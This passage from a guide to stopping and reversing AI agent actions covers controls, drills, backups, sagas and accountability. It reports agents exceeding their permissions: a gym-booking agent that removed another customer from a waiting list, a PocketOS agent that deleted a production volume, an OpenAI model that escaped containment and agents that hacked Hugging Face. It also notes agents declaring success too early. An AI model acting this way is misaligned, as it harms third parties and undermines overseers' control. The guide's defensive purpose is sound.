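*W* = *N* ÷ *r*

At 460 accounts a day, a tolerance of 1,000 accounts would have given Meta about 2.2 days to detect and stop the attack. The attacker who used METR's AI credits spent about $600,000 over three weeks, an average of nearly $29,000 a day, so a tolerance of $50,000 would have given METR less than two days.

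### Controls that stop or slow an agent

A pause holds an agent at its current step so that it can resume later. It is the least disruptive way to stop an agent, but it doesn't cancel commands the agent has already sent. If the agent has sent a cloud host a request to delete a volume, the host will continue the deletion during the pause.

Rate limits cap the number of actions in a given period, which gives people more time to stop a series of them. An online shop that limits its agents to 10 account recoveries a day and takes three days to notice an attack will lose at most 30 accounts. The limit has to apply to the combined total across all agents and routes. If each of 50 copies of the agent has its own limit of 10, the shop could lose 1,500 accounts in those three days.

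Spending limits do the same for money. At METR, a hard limit of $5,000 a day would have kept the loss to about $105,000 even if nobody had noticed for three weeks. But the provider can enforce a limit only on spending it has counted, so if its figures are two hours old, the attacker can continue for two hours after reaching the limit.

A circuit breaker automatically cuts off an activity when a measurement passes a threshold, as an electrical breaker does when the current is too high. Somebody chooses the threshold in advance, so nobody has to be available to make the decision at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists "budget and breaker" as one of seven functions of a system for controlling AI. The pairing makes sense because both can limit a series of actions with no person present.

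The threshold is difficult to set. Suppose the shop makes an average of 20 refunds a day, and customers ask for them independently. A breaker that trips at 30 refunds a day would stop legitimate work about eight times a year by chance. One that trips at 40 would do so about once in 50 years, but a thief could take 15 extra refunds on an ordinary day without tripping it. Real refunds also come in bursts, such as after a faulty delivery, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

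A breaker works better if it measures something that should never happen. Meta may handle so many password resets that an extra 460 a day would be hard to notice. A breaker that counted reset links sent to addresses not on the account could have tripped at the first one. It would have had to run separately from the check that failed, because otherwise the same bug could have disabled both.

A fleet-wide shutdown stops all of a company's agents at once. It is useful if an attacker has compromised a tool the agents share, or if a new version of the model behaves badly in every agent. The company can build it into a point every agent depends on, such as the broker that adds credentials or the service that runs the model. The company should also be able to cancel the agents' credentials, because a script that an agent has already started may keep running without the model. No agent should be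 able to turn the fleet back on.

Shutting down the fleet also stops useful work, including that of any agent containing an intruder. People may hesitate to use such a disruptive control while they are still unsure what has happened, which delays the decision. Smaller controls that stop one agent, one tool or one type of task are easier to use early.

Even a single request allows more choices than letting it run or blocking it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* names six types of interruption. The examples here apply them to an agent that wants to delete ten storage volumes:

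| Interruption | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent where it is | The agent waits while an engineer looks at the list |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person | The engineer responsible for the data decides |
| Narrow | Removes some of the agent's permissions | The agent can delete only staging volumes for the rest of the task |
| Modify | Changes the details of the request | The system replaces immediate deletion with deletion in 48 hours |
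| Defer | Holds the action until a condition is met | The deletion waits for a fresh backup |
| Roll back | Reverses a change that has already taken effect | The system restores a deleted volume |

Narrowing, modifying and deferring let the harmless part of a task continue, so a false alarm disrupts less work. The architecture can interrupt an agent at seven points, starting when it forms a plan. Its policy engine makes each decision in less than ten microseconds, which would have been fast enough to intervene even at PocketOS. That figure comes from a test of the engine's core, and the paper leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

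### When stopping halfway does more harm

A half-finished task can be worse than a finished one or one that never started. In the badly ordered key replacement described earlier, the checkout has no working key for five minutes, and the shop loses about 100 payments. If an engineer pauses the agent during those five minutes and spends half an hour investigating, the shop loses about 700 payments.

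Moving customer records between two databases carries a similar risk. Halfway through, some records are in the old database and some are in the new one, so a program that reads only one database will miss the rest. A single database transaction avoids this problem because the database discards the changes if the work stops before the commit. A task that spans several companies' services usually lacks this protection.

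The map should mark the safe places to stop in any task with several steps. If someone orders a stop between those places, the control can let the agent finish its current unit of work, such as one customer's records, and refuse to start the next. An immediate stop is still right if continuing would do more damage than leaving the work half-finished, for example if the agent is sending those records to a stranger.

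This also complicates the usual advice that controls should "fail closed", meaning that they block actions when they break. The five-plane architecture follows this rule by letting an action go ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. Blocking is sensible for an action that hasn't begun, but if the policy software failed partway through a key replacement, the checkout would have no working key until somebody repaired the software. The system could avoid this by getting permission for the whole replacement before cancelling anything.

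### How fast a stop can work

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, that a central system for its own research models can end a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

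OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which covers model training, evaluation and data processing. A 2026 report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, explains how a stop works. The monitoring software sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permission checks are cached, much as a stored "active" answer can keep a revoked token working. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. Control Room also fails closed, so a fault or tampering stops the output of every job it covers.

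The 35 seconds covers only execution time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives targets for some of the earlier stages, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives times for a real incident in September:

| Stage | OpenAI's published targets | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alert within 30 minutes after monitoring picks up the activity | Alert within 15 minutes |
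| Contact | No separate figure | A person acknowledged the alert 3 minutes later |
| Decision | Up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | No separate figure |
| Execution | Up to 35 seconds, from the November statement | The automatic shutdown failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about 2.5 hours later |

The targets add up to just over an hour, and the 35 seconds is about 1 per cent of that. OpenAI may have tightened the August targets since then. In September, the whole response took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, even though the alert and the first human response were quick. OpenAI announced Control Room after that failure.

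The 30-minute target starts only when monitoring has picked something up, and detection can take far longer than that. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, in an earlier case, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only a week later. After such a delay, stopping an agent in 35 seconds rather than 35 minutes makes little difference.

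The figure also covers only the model's output. A command that has already reached another company's service will continue, and so may a script that needs no further output from the model. At PocketOS, a 35-second stop would have been too slow even if somebody had ordered it the moment the deletion began. OpenAI's customers also can't assume that their own agents would stop as quickly, because Control Room covers research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate emergency procedures for the services it sells.

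### A completed map

The following map is for an invented online shop. The first table records the people and controls:

| Action and route | Point of no return | Who would notice | Contact at night | Who may stop it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a production volume in the host's dashboard | 48 hours after the request | Engineer on call, from an alert | Engineer on call, then a deputy | Either of them, by cancelling in the dashboard |
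| Delete a production volume through an API with no delay | Seconds after the command | Customers, when the checkout fails | Engineer on call and the host's support desk | Nobody |
| Retire the old payment key | Deletion of the key, seven days after the agent disables it | Payments engineer, from failed calls | Engineer on call | Either engineer, by enabling the key again |
| Refund a customer | 23:00, when the payment processor sends the day's refunds | Finance manager, from the daily total | The processor's emergency line | Finance manager or processor, by removing the refund from the batch |
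| Hand over an account that has no working recovery address | 24 hours after the request | Owner or recovery contact, from a notice | Owner or recovery contact | Either of them, with a link in the notice |

The second table applies the timing test, using the slowest plausible time for each stage:

| Action and route | Window | Detection | Contact | Decision | Execution | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
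| Volume, dashboard | 48 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Volume, API | Seconds | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | No control | No |
| Old payment key | 7 days | 31 days | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Refund at 22:30 | 30 minutes | 10.5 hours | None | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Account | 24 hours | 16 hours | None | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |

Adding staff cannot make the API deletion pass, so the shop has to keep agents away from any token that allows it. The payment key fails because the monthly tax report may not reveal the problem until weeks after the key is gone. Keeping the disabled key for 35 days would solve this. The window for stopping a refund is long in the morning but very short late in the evening. If the shop holds refunds made after 17:00 for the next day's batch, the finance manager can check them when she arrives.

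The shop should write down the assumptions behind the two passes. The dashboard deletion passes only if an engineer is on call at weekends, and the account passes only if the owner or the recovery contact reads messages every day.

### Testing the map with drills

The times in a new map are guesses until somebody measures them. In a drill, an agent starts a harmless version of the action, such as deleting a test volume, and an observer times each stage of the response. Most staff shouldn't know the date, and the organiser needs a way to end the drill if a real emergency begins.

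| Drill | What the organiser arranges | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | A deletion request at 03:00 on a Sunday | The time each stage takes |
| Absent approver | The engineer on call agrees not to answer | When the deputy responds, and whether the deputy's login can cancel the request |
| Failed alert | The main alert is off for the test volume | Whether any other signal reaches a person |
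| Failed stop | The usual stop button reports success but does nothing | When someone notices, and which control they try next |
| Outside help | The cloud host agrees to take part | How long staff take to reach someone there who can freeze the volume |

When an approver is absent, staff may find that the deputy receives the alert but lacks permission to act on it. The contact time in the map is then wrong, because contact time runs until someone who can stop the action responds. The failed stop is modeled on the September incident at OpenAI, where people had the alert within minutes but the automatic shutdown didn't work. Staff should learn to check the agent's log for new actions after they press the stop button.

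A few successful drills are weak evidence. If the response fails one time in ten, the chance that ten independent drills all succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent. It is more useful to run drills under bad conditions than to repeat easy ones, and to enter the slowest result in the map instead of the average. The company should run them again when it changes its cloud host or gives an agent a new tool, and when someone named in the map leaves.

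## Undoing changes to production systems

When nobody stops a harmful change in time, the company has to undo it. It may be able to return to an earlier version of the software, restore a saved copy of the data, or take further actions that offset the change. It can also prepare by delaying the destructive part of an operation, so that it only has to cancel the operation to undo it. The company often needs more than one of these methods because each repairs something different.

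### Returning to an earlier version

Companies usually keep the previous version of a program ready to run. If an agent installs version 12 of a shop's checkout and payments start to fail, an engineer can switch customers back to version 11 within minutes. This fixes the checkout but doesn't undo what version 12 already did. If it charged 200 customers twice, the shop still owes them refunds.

The data may also have changed in ways the old program can't handle. Suppose version 12 replaced the single "name" field in each customer's record with separate fields for first name and surname. Version 11 looks for the old field and fails. Engineers can avoid this by adding the new fields, keeping the old one up to date, and removing it only when they no longer expect to need version 11. If an agent deletes the old field before then because it seems unused, they can no longer go back to version 11.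 Engineers also need to check the old version's settings, since these can restore permissions that the company has withdrawn.

Engineers can also rewind the agent itself, but this doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. *Revisable by Design* notes that software can always roll back an agent's context, the information it has accumulated, by removing the latest part. An agent rewound to 10:00 has no record of the payment it sent at 10:05, so it may send the payment again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that guards against such repeats by recording irreversible effects and using the record to limit what a restored agent can retry.

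### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment. Restoring it removes the mistake, but also everything that customers and colleagues have done since. If orders arrive at a rate *r*, the last good snapshot was taken a time *s* before the mistake, and the restoration happens a time *d* after it, the number of orders lost is

*L* = *r* × (*s* + *d*)

If a shop takes 20 orders a minute and restores a snapshot from 30 minutes before the mistake three hours after it, the shop loses 20 × 210 = 4,200 orders. More frequent snapshots reduce only *s*, the 30 minutes between the snapshot and the mistake, but most of the loss comes from the three hours between the mistake and the restoration.

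The shop can avoid much of this loss by restoring the snapshot alongside the live system and copying back only the damaged records. This takes longer, and somebody has to work out which records the agent damaged, but it is usually better than overwriting a busy database. Overwriting also erases other changes made since the snapshot, just as restoring a whole file erased another writer's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

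Built-in undo commands can also restore less than people expect. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version tracker, while a merge of two lines of work was unfinished. It did not restore all of the merge's earlier state. They had provisionally rated that action as restorable, but the test showed that this was true only in some circumstances.

A task that touches several systems is even harder to reverse. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits files, adds database records, changes settings and calls a web service. Each of these systems tracks versions in its own way or not at all. The paper proposes giving every task an identifier that follows it into each system. Software could then reverse the whole task, using snapshots where a system keeps versions and compensating actions where it doesn't. If several agents are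 writing to the same data, reversing one agent's task must leave the others' changes intact. The paper presents this as a research challenge, not a finished product.

### Why a snapshot is not a backup

Many systems store snapshots with the data they protect. This makes the snapshots fast to create and restore, but one command or one stolen login could destroy both the data and its snapshots. A backup under separate control is a copy that the live system's credentials can't delete.

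| Event | Snapshot on the same volume | Copy in the same cloud account | Backup in a separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent overwrites a table | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| An agent deletes the volume | Usually lost | Survives | Survives |
| An intruder gets the cloud account's administrator login | Can be lost | Can be lost | Survives |

PocketOS was in the second row, and the copies that saved it were ones that Railway kept elsewhere.

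One way to keep control separate is to have a program in the backup account collect the copies, so the agent and the live system need no access to that account. Many storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents even an administrator from deleting a copy before a set date.

Separate control of backups doesn't help if every copy contains the mistake. Suppose an agent corrupts a few addresses every night, and the shop keeps each daily backup for a week. If nobody notices for ten days, every remaining copy contains corrupted addresses. The shop could also keep a few older copies, such as one from each of the past six months. It should practise restoring them too, because a backup job can appear to succeed for months while saving an empty file.

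### Railway's delayed deletion

A delay leaves the original data in place until people have had a chance to object. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how this works when a user deletes a storage volume in the company's dashboard:

1. The server checks that the user has access to the environment and is an administrator. The user must also pass a two-factor check if the account has one configured.
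2. The system calculates when the deletion will happen and records that time on the volume.
3. It emails the administrators, so that they can intervene.
4. It waits 48 hours for a signal. The timer runs in Temporal, software that keeps a history of each process and can resume it after a crash.
5. If a cancel signal arrives, the system clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
6. Otherwise, it destroys the data on disk, stops the volume's backups and updates its records.

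If an error interrupts the wait, the system clears the deletion time and reports the failure. The customer then still has a volume they meant to delete, which is easier to correct than losing one they meant to keep.

The API lacked this delay until late April 2026. Railway's update *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) says the API's delete command had removed volumes immediately, "with no recovery path". Customers could not recover deleted volumes themselves, but Railway's staff could recover PocketOS's volume.

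Abdelwahab's sample code has two ways around the delay. It deletes the volume immediately if the caller didn't ask for a delay or left out certain details, and it also accepts a signal to end the wait early and delete the volume. The code is simplified and doesn't establish which path the PocketOS command took. But any company that builds a delay will probably need similar exceptions, for example to remove illegal material at once, and has to decide who may use them.

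### Who may cancel a deletion, and who may hurry it

The person who requested a deletion is often the least likely to cancel it, because they believe it is right. The engineer on call, the owner of the data and every administrator should therefore also have the right to cancel, and each of them needs to receive notice of the pending deletion and be able to act on it. The delay before deletion gives people no protection if the only administrator's account belongs to an agent, or if only the agent reads the notices.

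An agent that may request a deletion should not also be able to shorten the delay before it takes effect. If its credential permits both "delete in 48 hours" and "set the delay to zero", it can delete immediately, whatever the dashboard shows. It could do so without hostile intent. For example, an agent that has run out of storage space may see that a volume awaiting deletion still counts towards the limit and look for a way to remove it faster.

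The same applies to backups. An intruder who steals the agent's token may delete the backups before touching the live data, so that the company has nothing to restore. Changing a setting can have the same effect as deleting a copy: if the agent can reduce the time that backups last from 30 days to one, it only has to wait. An online shop could divide these powers as follows:

| Operation | Who may do it |
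|---|---|
| Request a delayed deletion | The agent or any engineer |
| Cancel a deletion | The engineer on call, the data's owner or any administrator |
| Shorten or skip the delay | Two administrators together |
| Change who receives the notices | An administrator, with a message to the previous recipients |
| Delete backups or change how long they last | A backup administrator, using a separate account |

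A delay works better if the system disconnects the volume at the start. Any program that needs the volume then fails while the data still exists, and the failure alerts people who missed the email. A mistaken request causes an immediate outage, but reconnecting the volume ends it.

### Sagas: compensating in reverse order

Some tasks consist of several steps in different systems, and no snapshot covers them all. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. For steps *T*₁ to *Tₙ* with compensating actions *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, the result is either the complete task or, if the step after *Tⱼ* fails,

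*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's trade customers to a new ordering system:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up the new system at a new web address | Shut it down |
| 2 | Email 400 customers to tell them to order there | Email a correction |
| 3 | Connect the new system to the payment processor | Disconnect it |
| 4 | Delete the old system | Restore it from a backup |

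The payment processor rejects the connection, so step 3 fails. Step 4 never runs, and the old system still works. The agent has to compensate for step 2 and then step 1, so the full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁. The order matters because customers need to hear that the new address is wrong before it stops working.

But nobody can recall the first email. If a quarter of the customers haven't read the correction when they next place an order, 100 of them will go to an address that no longer exists. Redirecting the new address to the old system would be better than removing it. This doesn't exactly reverse step 1, but it deals with the consequence of step 2. Whoever designs the compensating actions has to understand the business as well as the software.

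The example also assumes that step 3 failed completely. If the connection worked for five minutes and the new system took 12 orders, shutting that system down would destroy those orders. Someone would first have to move them to the old system and check whether the customers had paid.

Changing the order of the steps would have prevented most of the trouble. The agent could have set up the new system, connected it to the payment processor and tested it before sending any email. It should have deleted the old system last, after a delay. *Cordon* (2026) applies this principle in software that sits between an agent and its tools. The software treats each task as one transaction and holds back irreversible effects until it has checked the whole task. This can't work for every task, because an agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can continue has to send the question partway through.

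### When the agent doesn't know whether an action worked

To compensate for an action, an agent has to know that the action took effect. If the confirmation of a payment gets lost, retrying may charge the customer twice, and refunding it may give away money the shop never received.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how agents handle lost confirmations. They ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault that let the change go through but hid the confirmation. The results below are for agents that simply tried again:

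| Models | Tasks completed normally | Of those, completed correctly after the fault | All trials with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small open models | 84% | 43% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 | 79% | 21% | 58% |

The commercial models did no better than the small ones, which suggests that the fix lies mainly outside the model. When every service could detect a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, the commercial models' success rate after the fault rose to 97 per cent, with no duplicates. A program usually arranges this by attaching an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time it sends the same request. The key has no effect if the service ignores it, as most of the test services originally did.

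Faults in the middle of a change were harder to handle. Agents that retried without first checking the system's state recovered in none of the four multi-part tasks, while checking first led to recovery in one. In another, the agent could not continue because Git had left a lock file behind.

The tests covered only 12 tasks on imitation services and, despite the benchmark's name, measured whether agents could finish a task correctly, not whether they could reverse one. Sah and colleagues left snapshots and sagas out of the comparison, partly because they couldn't take snapshots of remote cloud and payment services and the tasks had no compensating actions defined in advance. Many companies will face the same obstacles.

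### Research on undo for agents

Little research on agents that keep information between tasks covers undoing changes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works and found that 27, about 6 per cent, offered any kind of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's memory, so fewer than 27 can reverse effects on the outside world. The survey isn't exhaustive, but it included searches specifically for work on rollback, so the low count is unlikely to be the result of looking in the wrong places.

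GoEx, from 2024, was an early attempt at undoing an agent's actions. According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), it managed checkpoints and undo inside a single runtime, the program that runs the agent, and kept its recovery records there too. Those records could be lost if the runtime crashed. The same paper tested DeepSeek Harness, which also keeps its log inside one running program, and found that it lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault. A company should therefore store the record of an agent's actions where it will remain available if the agent crashes.

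Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. *STRATUS* comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, IBM Research and Tsinghua University. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on a related system, explains its undo mechanism: an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them, and a measure of severity determines whether a repair stays. If μ is the severity of the problem, the system keeps a repair only if

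μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

The system undoes any change that raises its measure of severity. For example, if an agent changes a memory limit and the share of failed checkouts rises from 3 to 8 per cent, the system restores the old limit and can try something else. On two sets of test problems, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. But the rule only works for harm that the severity measure covers, and deleting an archive that no program is currently reading might not raise the severity at all.

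*POLAR* makes a different criticism, that people can inspect this kind of rollback only after the actions have run. Its own system works out a possible undo sequence beforehand and, according to Waghmare and Sufi, rejects an action that is too hard to reverse. An approver can therefore check the undo sequence while it is still possible to refuse the action.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action. In OpenParallax, the working version, a component called Chronicle saves the affected file or setting before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The agent can't alter the snapshots, and only a command from the user can restore one. By default, Chronicle keeps at most 100 snapshots, each for up to 30 days. If the oldest snapshots are deleted first, an agent that overwrites 500 files in a minute would leave copies of only the last 100.

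Fokou acknowledges that Chronicle can't reverse a sent email or a call to another company's service, and recommends human approval for such actions. In the published tests, OpenParallax's checks blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks, but the tests don't measure restoration.

Agents are also unreliable judges of whether a repair has worked. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested agents on 20 realistic tasks in running live services. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Common failures included making repairs that didn't last, declaring success too early and taking actions the task didn't permit. After an agent reverses a change, a separate check should therefore confirm the result, and that check should be repeated some hours later.

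There is little evidence from real companies on practices such as rollback. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that support for these practices came mainly from code repositories and test systems. It identified one study of agent applications in production.

### The gym waiting list

A case from Australia shows how an agent can make a change it cannot reverse. In August 2026, ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models use other software, and found a way to book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list.

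According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, an agent booking a gym workout for a user named Andrew tested whether it could remove the person at the top of the list. The removal worked, and Andrew moved from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to undo the change, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back." Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. Adding the person back evidently required permission that the agent didn't have.

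The gym or its software supplier could easily have put the customer back in first place if somebody had told them before the class and they knew whom the agent had removed. After the class, they could only have offered something else, such as a guaranteed place in the next one. The removal fails Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact restoration because the agent had no authority to put the customer back. Their default policy requires approval before a change if the agent can't restore the exact earlier state. If the agent had tried to repair the list by looking for another flaw that let it add people, that would have been a second intrusion.

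The story rests largely on Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which made some readers sceptical. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April and describes the removal as reported, not established. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) took the report seriously enough to publish advice the day after it appeared. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services.

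### The costs of keeping an undo option

Storage is usually the smallest cost. If a shop has a database of 2 terabytes and keeps a full copy for each of 30 days, it needs 60 terabytes. If about 2 per cent of the data changes each day and the shop stores one full copy plus the daily changes, it needs

2 + 29 × 0.04 = 3.16 terabytes

Agents can increase this figure considerably because each test copy they make of a database may have its own snapshots and deletion delay.

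Backups are harder to reconcile with privacy duties. European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but a backup keeps a copy of what was erased. The off-site copies that rescued PocketOS still held data that a customer's command had apparently destroyed. Chronicle has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an agent that deletes a customer's file at her request would first save a copy. Ding and colleagues add that deleted information can survive in summaries, search indexes and stored prompts derived from it.

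The company can limit how long it keeps backups and tell customers how long that is. It should also keep a minimal list of completed erasure requests outside the backups and reapply it after every restoration, or a customer's deleted account will reappear. Another approach is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key. Destroying every copy of the key makes that person's data unreadable in all backups at once. This is deliberately irreversible, so an agent shouldn't do it without approval.

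An undo option can also make people less careful about what they approve. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted attacks. They then simulated saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it, so that the change could be undone and no longer needed approval. This removed 14 approval prompts in runs with planted attacks, but only one of about 1,900 in ordinary runs. The simulated copies restored all 15 files exactly, but nobody would have seen the prompts that might have revealed an attack.

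Even so, undo can be worth having if it makes approvers careless. Suppose agents make ten harmful requests. Approvers catch 60 per cent of them when they believe that the effects are permanent, so four get through. When they know that an undo option exists, they catch only 30 per cent, and seven get through. If undo succeeds with probability *u*, the expected number of permanent mistakes is 7 × (1 − *u*), which is less than four whenever

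*u* > 3/7 ≈ 0.43

If undo works nine times out of ten, fewer than one of the seven mistakes will be permanent on average, although each may cause an outage before it is undone. If undo doesn't work because nobody has tested the backups, the company ends up with seven permanent mistakes instead of four. These rates are invented, but they show why an approval screen shouldn't just label an action "reversible". It could instead give the deadline for undoing the action, the data that would be lost in a restoration and the date of the last successful test.

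## Making named people responsible for stopping and reversing

An undo option helps only if somebody uses it before its deadline. A company that delays deletions by 48 hours can still lose a database if three engineers each assume another has dealt with the alert. The usual remedy is to make a named person accountable, meaning she must get the problem fixed and explain what happened. Accountability differs from legal liability, which determines who pays compensation and usually falls on a company.

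### When it is fair to hold someone accountable

It is fair to hold a person accountable for stopping or reversing an action only if she had all of the following:

- the right to do it or order it
- the information that something was wrong and that a remedy existed
- a control that worked
- enough time to use it

These conditions also determine whether accountability is useful. Blaming an engineer who had no working control does not help the colleague who takes the next shift. People can usually still reverse an action after it is too late to stop it. They lose that chance when the last good copy expires, or when others have acted on the changed data and nobody can restore the earlier state.

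In the PocketOS deletion, no single person met the conditions at first. Crane was entitled to ask for his data back, but he couldn't restore it himself and didn't know about Railway's off-site copies. Railway could restore the data but didn't until Crane reached its chief executive. In the gym case, Andrew had the information but not the permission to reverse the removal. The gym, which did have permission, may not have had the information.

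Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion once it began, but the conditions for accountability also apply to earlier decisions. Someone left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and someone at Railway decided that the API would delete volumes without a delay. Those people had far more time to think than the nine seconds the deletion took. If an action fails the timing test, accountability for it belongs with whoever gave the agent access or designed the route.

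### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The person is usually the nearest operator, who had little control over what the machine did.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut, and much of the blame later fell on them. An engineer whose stop button shows success while the agent keeps working is in a similar position.

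Some common ways of supervising agents create a moral crumple zone:

| Arrangement | What the person lacks | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer approves 200 deletions a day | Time | Send her only the deletions that nobody can reverse |
| An engineer on call can pause the agent but can't cancel commands it has sent | A working control | Give her access to the host's cancel function |
| A support manager answers for account recoveries but sees only monthly totals | Information | Alert her when daily recoveries jump |
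| A junior engineer watches the agent but needs a director's permission to stop it | The right to stop | Let her stop it first and report afterwards |
| A customer accepts terms that make him responsible for everything the agent does | Usually information and control | Limit his responsibility to actions he could see and refuse |

If an approver needs ten minutes to check what depends on a volume, 200 requests would take her more than 33 hours. She can't check them all in a working day, so her signature on each one would mainly protect whoever designed the process.

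Approvers miss a lot even with enough time. About 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers let a plainly dangerous command through, so dismissing one person for the same mistake would probably not make the next approver better. The company would do more good by changing what approvers see and how many requests they get.

Naming a supervisor on paper doesn't solve the problem either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who has a job title, but not whether that person receives the alerts or can log in at three in the morning.

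Elish bases her argument on a few detailed cases, which show how misplaced blame arises but not how common it is. Her argument also doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. If an engineer had a clear preview, ten minutes to read it and a working "refuse" button, but approved the deletion without reading the preview, she is accountable for that approval.

### A sample assignment

In an online shop, the agent's business owner could be the manager whose department benefits from its work and who can change or end its use.

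| Job | Account recovery | Credential change | Production deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of customer support (deputy: operations director) | Head of payments (deputy: finance director) | Head of online sales (deputy: head of engineering) |
| Approver | Recovery specialist (deputy: another specialist) | Payments engineer (deputy: another payments engineer) | The data's engineer and a second engineer (deputy for either: a third engineer) |
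| Person on call who stops it | Security analyst (deputy: support shift leader) | Engineer on call (deputy: backup engineer on call) | Engineer on call (deputy: backup engineer on call) |
| Person who restores | Account security specialist (deputy: security manager) | Administrator of the secret store (deputy: security manager) | Backup administrator (deputy: second backup administrator) |

The person who restores does different work in each column. After a bad account recovery, she locks the account, returns it to its owner and helps the owner warn contacts. After a bad credential change, she usually issues a new secret. After a deletion, she restores the data and checks it against other records. For high-value accounts, the shop would need a second approver, as it does for deletions.

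A small company can't fill each of these posts with a different person. In a company with three employees, the business owner could also be the approver, unless she requested the action herself. Keeping the restoring job separate is more important, because an agent running on the backup administrator's laptop may be able to reach the backup login. An outside IT firm could hold that login instead.

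The real list should contain names and phone numbers as well as job titles, and it goes out of date quickly. If it names 40 people and 15 per cent of staff leave each year, about three of the 40 will have left within six months. The shop could add updating the list to its procedure for closing a departing employee's accounts, and refuse to run an agent that has no current business owner.

### Why one person answers for the outcome

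Several people can safely hold the right to stop an action because they don't need to coordinate. If two engineers cancel the same deletion, the result is the same as if one had. Suppose each of three people has a 70 per cent chance of noticing an alert and acting on it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

Reversals need coordination. If one engineer restores last night's snapshot while another copies individual records back into the live database, they may erase each other's work. Someone also has to choose between restoring at once, which loses recent orders, and repairing the records slowly while the shop stays closed. That is a business decision, so the business owner should make it and answer for the result.

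Sharing responsibility can also leave routine work undone. Suppose an engineer with sole responsibility for testing the backups does so in 90 per cent of months. If three people share the job, each may assume the others have done it and test in only 40 per cent of months. The chance that anyone tests the backups in a given month is then 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. These rates are invented, but a company can calculate its own from the dates of past tests.

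After someone stops the agent, the business owner decides whether to resume the task, undo it or compensate the people it harmed, and she tells those people what happened. She must also get the cause fixed. She can delegate any of this work but remains accountable for it. A deadline for her decision, such as four hours, prevents a paused task from being forgotten.

People with the right to stop an action need protection if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs £500 and a deletion that nobody stops costs £50,000. If *p* is the chance that the deletion is harmful, stopping it is worthwhile when

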